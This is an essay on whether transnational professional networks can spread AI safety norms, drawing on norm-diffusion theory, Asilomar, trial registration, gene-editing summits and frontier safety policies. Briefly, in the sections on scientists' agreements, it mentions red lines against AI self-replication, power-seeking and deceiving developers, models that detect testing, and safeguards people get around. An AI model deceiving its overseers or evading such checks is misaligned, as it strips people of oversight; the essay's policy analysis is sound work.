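# Can transnational professional networks spread AI safety norms across jurisdictions?

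## What it means for a safety norm to cross a border

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and people in nearly every country use them. If a country requires a precaution only of its own companies, its citizens are still exposed to systems released by companies elsewhere. States usually address this kind of problem with a treaty, an agreement that binds those that accept it under international law. But Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, because the companies add to national strength, and that anyone who wants safer AI should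 turn to the people who build it as well as to governments.

Those people belong to professional networks, which link people in the same line of work across employers and countries through informal contact, an association or a union. Whether such networks can spread safety practices from one country to another without a treaty depends a good deal on who is in them.

### Who the networks are

Researchers and engineers at the companies design and train the models. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes their past influence to a shared culture and to bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm an employer who will not agree and to withstand the harm to themselves. Skilled people were scarce, and Belfield cites a newspaper report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Stock also weakens their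 bargaining power, because an engineer whose savings are in the employer's shares loses money when a release is delayed. The scarcity may not last, either. Reis noted in 2025 that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened.

Academics have less control over the technology than people who work at AI companies, but more control over the profession, because they train its new members, review its papers and run many of its conferences. They can also criticise a company without risking their jobs, unless the company pays for their research.

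Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and screen out violent material. Many work job by job through online platforms, and many live in poorer countries. Writers on AI activism tend to leave them out; Reis acknowledges their "invisible" labour in a footnote, then reserves the term "AI worker" for researchers and engineers. According to Belfield, the Tech Workers Coalition, which has tried to organise people across the industry, stressed the gap in power between a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a contractor on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Contractors may well see a model's worst output, but the company can replace them very quickly, and they will probably put pay and steady work ahead of the testing of next year's model.

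Unions turn scattered employees into a party the employer has to deal with, but their ability to do so depends largely on national law. In November 2026, Google opened its British offices to recruiters from the union Prospect after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Global union federations, such as UNI Global Union for services and IndustriALL for manufacturing, mining and energy, have national unions rather than individual workers as members. Their main instrument with a multinational is the framework agreement, a negotiated text that sets standards for the company's operations worldwide.

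### Safety norms and three levels of adoption

Political scientists generally define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, the wording used in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). The paper adds that a sense of "oughtness" separates norms from other rules. People who break a norm meet disapproval and feel they owe an explanation. A safety norm is therefore a shared expectation about how people should build, test or release AI, or when they should refuse to, whether or not any law requires it.

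One AI safety norm is the expectation that a developer will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. Another is that a developer will publish a frontier safety policy, a set of written rules that tie the testing and protection of its most capable models to the dangers they pose. A third is a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, which staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, want to bargain for in London. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes organisers who want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that may let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. They have not won this right. Two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British state body for disputes between employers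 and unions, for a ballot on recognition, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December.

An organisation can adopt a norm in words, by a public statement; in policy, by a written internal rule; or in practice, by changed conduct that someone can observe. The levels look different for each norm:

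| Norm | In words | In policy | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | An executive says that powerful models ought to face safety tests | An internal rule names the tests and the person who can stop a release | The tests take place in time, and a bad result delays a release |
| Frontier safety policy | The company promises to write one | The company issues rules with danger thresholds and matching duties | A model reaches a threshold and the promised protections are in place |
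| Right to refuse | Management says it respects conscience | A contract grants the right | Somebody refuses, and keeps both job and prospects |

Anyone counting adoptions needs to keep the levels separate, because statements are easy to make and easy to count. Frontier safety policies are especially easy to misread, since a company can meet the expectation that it publish one without changing its behaviour. Statements still carry some information. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from a change in behaviour, and their example is the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, a company that feels obliged to justify skipping a test acknowledges that people expect one.

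### Five steps

For a safety norm to cross a border and hold on the other side, it has to pass five steps:

1. Agreement. People in the network settle what they expect, precisely enough that two of them would recognise the same breach.
2. Adoption by a first company, at least in policy.
3. Transfer to other companies and countries. Inside a multinational, headquarters can order it. Between rivals nobody can.
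4. Verification, which means that someone other than the company checks that it keeps its promise.
5. A cost for breach, such as lost staff, lost customers, a court order or public disgrace.

A 2018 case shows how a norm can cross a border without clear evidence that it changed practice. About fifty AI researchers announced that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems and they feared the result would be weapons that select and kill targets on their own. Opposition to such weapons was already widespread in the field. By Belfield's count, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter against them. KAIST faced the boycott before it had made any promise, and it soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The norm had crossed a border quickly, with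 no state involved. But Belfield records no inspection of the centre, so the case shows only that KAIST adopted the norm in words. KAIST is also a university, and it depends on foreign colleagues in a way that a company may not.

Norms have also spread between rival companies. A paper summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* traces how several competing firms changed their practices on police use of facial recognition. Nonprofit groups did the research, workers and investors took it up, and the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality added public pressure. Employees were one of at least four forces, and it is hard to say what they would have achieved alone.

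### Theories of how norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few states to adopt it. Once enough states have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which other states follow because they want to conform, look legitimate, or think well of themselves. In the third stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without debating it. Many norms never reach this stage. Their main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early American meeting for women's rights, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

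Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point, after which adoption spreads quickly, before a third of all states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines added little to the campaign against them, whereas British and French support in 1997 may have set off the rapid spread of the ban. In AI, the relevant actors are often companies and only a handful work at the frontier, so the fraction that has adopted a norm matters much less than whether the critical ones have. A promise to test for dangerous abilities achieves more when one leading laboratory makes it than when fifty small firms do, if the small firms' models cannot have those abilities.

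Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that professional training instils values along with technique. Doctors, for example, learn to put life first, and members of a profession can carry its values into whatever organisation employs them. Those values can lead professionals to resist new norms as readily as to support them. Economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty norms whose benefits they could not quantify. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that norm entrepreneurs usually need states to endorse their cause, though they allow exceptions, such as a campaign in which environmentalists pressed McDonald's directly to give up its clamshell sandwich boxes. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that opposition from great powers can even help a new norm take off.

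Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) deals with a narrower situation, in which local activists are blocked by their own government. They turn to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or institutions to press for the change. The theory is called the "boomerang" because the pressure returns to where it started, and *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it as a local-international-local pattern. Employees can try the same thing with an employer. Staff at a subsidiary who get nowhere with local managers might go to colleagues, unions or legislators in the country where the parent company is based. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse, in which international groups begin campaigns and then seek local partners. It is fair to ask whose demand such a campaign represents when well-paid researchers in San Francisco or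 London speak for data workers in Nairobi.

Scholars of policy diffusion study why one government's choices affect another's. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes four channels of diffusion, which apply to companies with little adjustment.

Coercion means that a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives through threats, loan conditions or terms of trade. It can stop a norm as well as spread it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found that state governments held cities back by passing laws that overrode local ones. The tobacco industry had encouraged this strategy.

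Competition spreads practices that help an actor against its rivals. Simmons and colleagues explain how a high standard can survive while every competitor keeps to it, then collapse when one abandons it, because the rest fear losing business. A norm of spending a month on safety testing is vulnerable to this. But competition can favour a norm if customers come to insist on tested models.

Learning means changing a belief because of what happened to others. It requires visible results, which puts safety norms at a disadvantage because they succeed when harm does not occur. Simmons and colleagues also warn that learners can draw the wrong lesson.

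Imitation is copying someone to resemble them. Shipan and Volden distinguish it from learning with the example of two children. The child who learns avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, while the child who imitates jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Smaller cities imitated their larger neighbours' smoking laws, but the effect was short-lived. A company that copies a market leader's safety policy for appearances has adopted the norm in policy but may never put it into practice.

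### Protecting oneself and protecting others

Much of the evidence on cross-border worker action concerns labour standards, and it is hard to apply to AI because labour standards mostly protect the workers who demand them, while AI safety mostly protects other people. A seamstress who campaigns for an unlocked fire exit has a motive because she may need it one day, and she can check every morning whether the door is locked. An engineer who argues for another month of testing bears part of the burden of the delay, while the benefit goes to strangers, many of them abroad, who will never know that the test protected them. If the company quietly drops the test, nobody outside notices until something goes wrong.

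Google's workforce made both kinds of demand in 2026. In July union leaders brought the chief executive a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 workers, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The London staff, by Steinhorn's account, organised in large part over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The two kinds of demand overlap somewhat, since a right to refuse also protects the refuser's conscience and job, and an AI catastrophe would almost certainly harm the people who built the system too. But an engineer who speaks up bears the personal risk alone, while several billion people share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

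Finnemore and Sikkink say that the motives of norm entrepreneurs are hard to explain without empathy and altruism. They also report Keck and Sikkink's finding that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to harm is short. The campaign against slavery succeeded, while the campaign against alcohol, which had many of the same organisers, did not. Norms against smoking grew stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders. A refusal to build automated weapons that kill people fits this pattern more closely than testing before release does, because an untested model harms people only after it is released, perhaps through a malicious user, and the harm may be of a kind that has no precedent. If the finding holds for AI, networks should find it easier to spread refusals of weapons work than rules on testing, even where the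 tests would save more lives.

Unions may be able to narrow the gap. Belfield takes from labour economics the idea that unions both raise their members' wages and give them a voice in what the firm does. Belfield also notes that employee groups at American companies have used that voice to press management for public stands on LGBT rights, a cause that extends well beyond their own workplace. Pay and job security give people a reason to join a union, which can then make demands on behalf of people outside the firm, though it may drop those demands if the employer offers better pay or job security in exchange.

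## How researchers agree on a norm and get colleagues to keep it

Scientists have practice at reaching agreement because much of their work is deciding which claims to accept. When a network of experts also agrees on what governments ought to do, political scientists call it an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, says its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. A whole profession seldom qualifies. Economists, for example, have similar training and publish in the same journals, but half of them may oppose a policy that the other half proposes.

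These communities gain influence when governments are unsure. Officials facing a new technical problem may not know where their country's interests lie, and Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of studies on the subject explains that they may infer those interests from how their advisers describe the problem.

### How experts persuade governments

Haas had earlier studied pollution in the Mediterranean. The coastal states adopted a joint plan in 1975, although relations between several of them were very poor. Many of their governments were thinking of oil from tankers. Marine scientists argued that sewage, farm runoff and industrial waste from the land mattered more, and in 1980 the states agreed a protocol that covered these as well. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, argues that the plan strengthened the experts' position at home. They worked together across borders and steered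 their governments towards new aims, so national policies grew more alike. This is evidence that governments adopted new policies, but it does not show whether the sea became cleaner.

Adler's case began in the United States, where physicists, economists and strategists worked out a theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the theory was that defences against missiles could make both sides less safe, since each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jerome Wiesner, who had been staff director of a government study of the subject, wrote afterwards that the study had convinced him no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life. Many military officers found the theory odd, but the American government brought it to negotiations with the Soviet Union, where officials had tended to regard defence as harmless. In 1972 the two states signed the Anti-Ballistic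 Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences. Adler adds that the community was made up of several factions with some common ground against shared rivals, so experts apparently do not need to agree on everything.

In both cases, the experts' ideas reached other countries largely through governments and led to an agreement between states. The two studies are therefore better evidence that experts can bring rival governments to see a problem in the same way than that experts can spread ideas without governments.

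Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gathered from earlier research the conditions under which experts tend to persuade. They come under five headings:

1. Uncertainty. The issue is new or complex and matters politically, or decision-makers are unhappy with what they have tried so far.
2. Access. The experts can reach the people who decide, and can anticipate what other parties want.
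3. Timing. They arrive while the terms of the debate are still open, or they deal with technical detail rather than broad political beliefs.
4. Coalition. They are more united and surer of their aims than their rivals, and they share professional norms and high status.
5. Coherence of the field. Respected numbers exist, the subject is a natural system rather than a social one, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.

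Cross hypothesizes that unity matters most, and that it comes from professional training and personal relationships as much as from shared knowledge. Cross also reports objections to the approach. Some critics think that scholars overstate how easily experts reach decision-makers. Others suspect that experts may be serving their careers or their countries, or that they win by political bargaining like everybody else.

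In 2020 Belfield judged that the AI community in the United States and Europe met all five conditions, but expected its opportunity for influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed. That opportunity has since narrowed, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act have settled questions that were open then. The fifth condition is also doubtful. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers have no way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens that is comparable to the methods of arms inspectors. They give the example of inspectors who measured neutrons to distinguish a Russian missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside.

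All five conditions concern persuading somebody in authority. They have little to do with whether a biologist who agreed at a conference not to run an experiment later runs it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another scientist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 joining DNA from different organisms had become easy enough for many laboratories to do. Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to hold back from two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. The request, which had no legal force in any country, covered experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked DNA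 from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, and some came from Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Many disliked the idea of restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers told them that a laboratory might face ruinous lawsuits if a worker or a neighbour fell ill, and by most accounts this helped persuade them to accept limits. The participants agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments.

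Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the pause. That is an organiser's opinion, but a breach would have been hard to hide because the field was small and its members followed one another's work closely. The pause was also short. It first protected the scientists and technicians who handled the bacteria, which makes it more like the seamstress's fire exit than like AI safety.

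Funding bodies backed the norm almost from the start. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to observe the pause. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar terms into detailed guidelines and made its grants conditional on them. This made the institutes a gatekeeper, a body that controls something professionals need and can refuse it to those who break a norm. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the institutes had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and its leaders later had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee. Companies that took no grants had no such obligation, though many said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

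Because the grants came so soon after the agreement, we cannot tell from Asilomar how much persuasion achieves without them. An experiment with software developers suggests that a published code, which is what most professional bodies offer, may achieve very little by itself. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical choices at work. Some participants first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, and were told to take it into account. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not read it. The treatment was only a few minutes of reading, and participants had nothing to lose when answering questions about invented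 cases, so the result leaves open whether years of training do more.

### The medical journals' rule

A drug company that runs five trials can publish only the two that went well. If it has to enter every trial in a public register before the first patient joins, outsiders can at least see that the other three existed. Experts had recommended registration for years. A 1997 American law required it for some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, between May and July 2004 the National Institutes of Health had registered 95 per cent of the trials it funded that the law covered, while the pharmaceutical industry had registered only 66 per cent of its own.

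In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group including editors of some of the most prestigious journals, announced that its members would not consider reports of unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling patients, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the deadline. The rows for funders and sponsors cover only trials that tested a treatment or other intervention.

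| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations registering | 667 | 1,969 |

Most of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September, and it went well beyond what American law required. The number of drug or device studies outside the law's scope that commercial sponsors had registered rose from 77 in May to 1,348 by October. No government had told hospitals in other countries to use an American website, yet by October 59 per cent of the universities, foundations and similar bodies using the register were outside the United States. More than half of the trials that this group added over the summer took place abroad. By 2007 the register held 36,249 trials from about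 140 countries, according to *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007).

The count has no control group, and scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had made undisclosed results a public issue at the time. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin said the scandals had shown the public why registers mattered, but that the "avalanche" of registrations began only after the editors' announcement. The timing of the weekly peak supports this. However, part of the jump was a backlog, because the editors had asked for the registration of trials that had begun long before, so the summer's pace could not have lasted.

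Companies registered many trials but often left out important information. Registration is useful only if a company states in advance what it will measure, since otherwise it can pick whichever result looks best. Companies left the field for the main outcome blank in 24 per cent of their new entries. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Some companies had also been entering phrases like "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Merck had done so in 91 per cent of its records in May but in less than 1 per cent by October, which suggests that a company could correct the problem quickly when it wanted to. Ripple, Tse and Zarin (2005), in *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded*, explain that the register's staff could not decide whether an entry met the editors' standard. The editors had to decide, and they would see the entry only when a manuscript arrived.

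The editors' rule had several advantages over a code of ethics. It was precise, and anyone could look up a registration and its date. Researchers who broke it could not publish the trial in a leading journal, and a trial that no leading journal will print does little for a scientist's career or a drug's sales. A single journal that turned away unregistered trials would have lost papers to its rivals, but because the most prestigious journals acted together, researchers had few equally good alternatives.

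### The gene-edited babies

The organisers of Asilomar had kept human genetic engineering off the agenda. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it a practical question, and the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China called a summit in Washington. The twelve-member organising committee included Paul Berg and two scientists from China, Duanqing Pei and Qi Zhou. Its statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues, National Academies), declared that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, and then only under proper regulation. It also acknowledged that each nation kept the authority to regulate what happened on its territory.

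By early 2018 scientific societies and ethics bodies had issued at least sixty further reports and statements on the subject. That November He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, supposedly to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had known of the plan and objected privately, but none raised a public alarm.

News of He Jiankui's experiment broke on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong, where he was due to speak. The committee let the talk go ahead. Its chair, David Baltimore, then condemned the experiment and told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Baltimore and Lovell-Badge argue in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that the 2015 statement still had some value, because it gave the committee a standard by which to judge the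 experiment within hours. They know of no later attempt to repeat the experiment, but they are reluctant to credit the statements for this. They also concede that scientists have no way to monitor laboratories around the world.

A funder or journal would have had trouble stopping this experiment, because He Jiankui had already found the money and publication comes only after the children have been born. A fertility clinic with a strict licence might have stopped it. Trial registration, a norm that medical editors had spread, did help to expose the breach of a different norm, but only after the twins had been born. He Jiankui had entered the trial in a Chinese register earlier that month, long after it began, and a journalist found the entry.

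The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, and in December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's health and science ministries had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003, but the ban carried no criminal penalty. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Scientists had supplied a standard that nearly everyone recognised, but it took a government to impose heavy penalties for breaking it.

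### What AI scientists have agreed

AI researchers have copied the summit more readily than the journals' rule. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together senior scientists, mainly from China, North America and Britain. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signers included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. They named five red lines: an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants asked for ways to verify such limits across borders.

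The International AI Safety Report has a more official standing. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which is probably one reason so many governments could support it. In Adler's terms, its contributors share causal beliefs and standards of evidence but not a common policy.

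The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. The first edition, which followed a meeting in April 2025, had more than a hundred contributors from eleven countries. It sorted the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries. Engineers at rival companies in rival states rarely put their names to the same text, but this list includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft and, on the Chinese side, of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and India's technology ministry also took part.

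They agreed mostly on what to study. The priorities include tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model whose parameters are free to download. A companion text comes closer to guiding conduct, with ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it. Some of the principles are easy to apply with existing tools, while others remain research problems, especially where many agents interact.

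Bengio and colleagues say agreement came easily because sharing a research agenda serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They describe the Consensus as a scientific document rather than a policy one. Following the journal editors' rule or the Asilomar pause meant giving something up, but a company can support research into better tests without promising to use them or to delay anything if a model fails.

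It is hard to attribute any change in a developer's conduct to these texts. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt best practices. When they added a fourth area in 2026, preparing society for failures and misuse, they were partly admitting that prevention had fallen short. Some of their findings also bear on the Beijing red lines. On certain benchmarks, AI systems now outperform experts with doctorates at biological and chemical tasks that could aid misuse, and developers release these systems with safeguards that people can consistently get around. Developers are also handing over major parts of safety testing and oversight to AI systems. Whether either development crosses a red line is debatable, because the Beijing text sets no thresholds and nobody is responsible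 for ruling on it. The 2015 statement on gene editing had the same gap, since it set conditions for going ahead but named no one to decide when they had been met.

These meetings may still matter in the long run. The arms controllers of the 1950s wrote for years before any government negotiated on their terms. Some of the scientists who signed in Beijing, including Yao and Russell, also sit on the steering committee in Singapore. If the United States and China ever want to negotiate, both will have advisers who already use the same vocabulary. That would be similar to what was achieved in the Mediterranean, but it would depend on governments taking the advice.

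### Whether the community is too narrow

The overlap in names supports a common criticism. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe a close-knit community that grew out of the study of human extinction and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They argue that its web forums, career advice and prize competitions reinforce one another, so that newcomers learn which risks count as serious along with how to study them. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), object that engineers cannot decide what society should regard as safe by technical means alone. Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross discusses, similarly worried that experts in general might reflect their own background and interests more than their expertise.

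Defenders reply that the description fits only one part of a larger field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers and found a wide range of practical work on ordinary failures of AI systems, much of it continuous with older engineering. But they share some of the critics' concern, because they think presenting safety as a matter of human extinction may put off researchers who work on other harms. The Singapore text also no longer fits the stereotype as closely. Its 2026 priorities include child sexual abuse material, chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and consumer protection, and much of its steering committee works in Singapore or China, far from the Californian circles where effective altruists have been prominent.

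Another reply is that some narrowness helps. If Cross is right that united communities persuade better, a broader community might have more legitimacy but less effect. Participants at Asilomar agreed in a few days partly because the organisers left weapons and human engineering for another time. The strength of this defence depends on the task. A small group can reasonably advise on whether a safeguard works, because other specialists can check the answer. The critics have the stronger case when the question is how much risk the public should bear in return for faster medical research. No trade union appears among the contributors' affiliations in the Singapore list.

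### Whether AI has a gatekeeper

AI's closest equivalent to a medical journal is the large conference, where the field publishes much of its academic research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest, required every paper to discuss its broader impact on society, including possible harm, but authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors could answer "no" to the question about harmful effects if they gave a reason. The International Conference on Machine Learning later introduced impact statements too, and supplied a ready-made sentence for authors who saw no consequences worth highlighting. In the terms of the earlier table, the conferences adopted the norm in policy but gave authors an easy way to avoid it in practice.

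Conferences have done better with a norm that is easier to check. In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect authors to release the code behind their results. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported in 2021 that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from about half in 2018. Reviewers can check for a link to code more easily than they can judge whether a paragraph about social consequences is sincere.

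Safety research itself has room for stricter rules. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that nine discussed their own limitations but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie did all the coding alone, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which researchers readily admit weaknesses and hardly anyone checks their findings. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that conferences, funders and laboratories would apply together, because a laboratory that adopted it alone would publish more slowly than its rivals, a problem the medical editors solved by acting at the same time.

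Even a strict conference would have little influence over the companies that build the most capable systems. A drug company needs journals because doctors read them before prescribing, but an AI company can let customers try a model on its website. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report without going through a conference, and withheld the model's size and the data and computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Universities depend on conferences far more, so a publication rule would most affect the people least likely to build a dangerous system. A conference that excluded authors for breaking safety norms would also need members from several countries to accept its decisions, and disputes over sanctions make that harder.

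Conferences have some indirect influence because many researchers want to publish, and a company that forbids it may find hiring harder. This gave academics and their societies more leverage when talent was scarcer and companies competed for it partly by promising openness. Businesses and governments control the things developers cannot easily do without, especially cloud computing and chips, so professional networks would have to persuade them to use that control.

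## How frontier safety policies spread between companies and countries

By the end of 2025, a little over two years after the first frontier safety policy was published, twelve companies from four countries had published one, although no conference or journal could have made OpenAI or Amazon do so. Few AI safety norms have such a clear record of dates and documents, so this is probably the best available test of whether people in the field can spread a practice between rival companies and across borders, and of how much help they need from governments.

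### A proposal and its first adopters

The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a small group in Berkeley, California, that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023), METR proposed that each developer work out in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its existing protections, and pause if its models passed that limit before the protections improved. METR wanted every policy to cover limits, protections, tests, the response to a bad result, and some way for outsiders to notice a breach.

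One of its examples was a model that could coach a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that no user could get that help and that no thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that could not keep users from getting that help would withhold the model even from its own staff, and one that could not protect the weights from theft would stop developing further models with that ability.

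METR's staff tried to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who wanted a moratorium could expect the tests to trigger one, while those who thought the worry premature could expect the tests to find nothing. METR's staff did not think voluntary promises would be enough, and hoped that regulators would later draw on the practices companies had tried out and the people who had run them. They also suggested an exception that would let a developer carry on if it thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

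Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before METR's proposal appeared. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", which require stricter safeguards for more capable models and are based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The group behind these policies was small, and some of its members later held influential positions in government and industry. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of its proposal's content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Karnofsky later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

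Anthropic hoped its rivals would follow, and Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description is fair for OpenAI, which published a trial version in December 2023, but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight months and published its framework four days before a government summit on AI safety opened in Seoul.

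### Summits and deadlines

Politicians were involved almost from the start. METR's proposal cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discussed responsible scaling. Donelan also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the companies were to cover, starting with "responsible capability scaling", which was METR's idea under a slightly longer name. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that companies would state in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. Six companies had responded by 27 October 2023, including Amazon, Microsoft and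 Meta, but those three did not publish full frontier safety policies until 2025.

At Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to test whether its models had reached them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The signers included Mistral of France; Naver and Samsung of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

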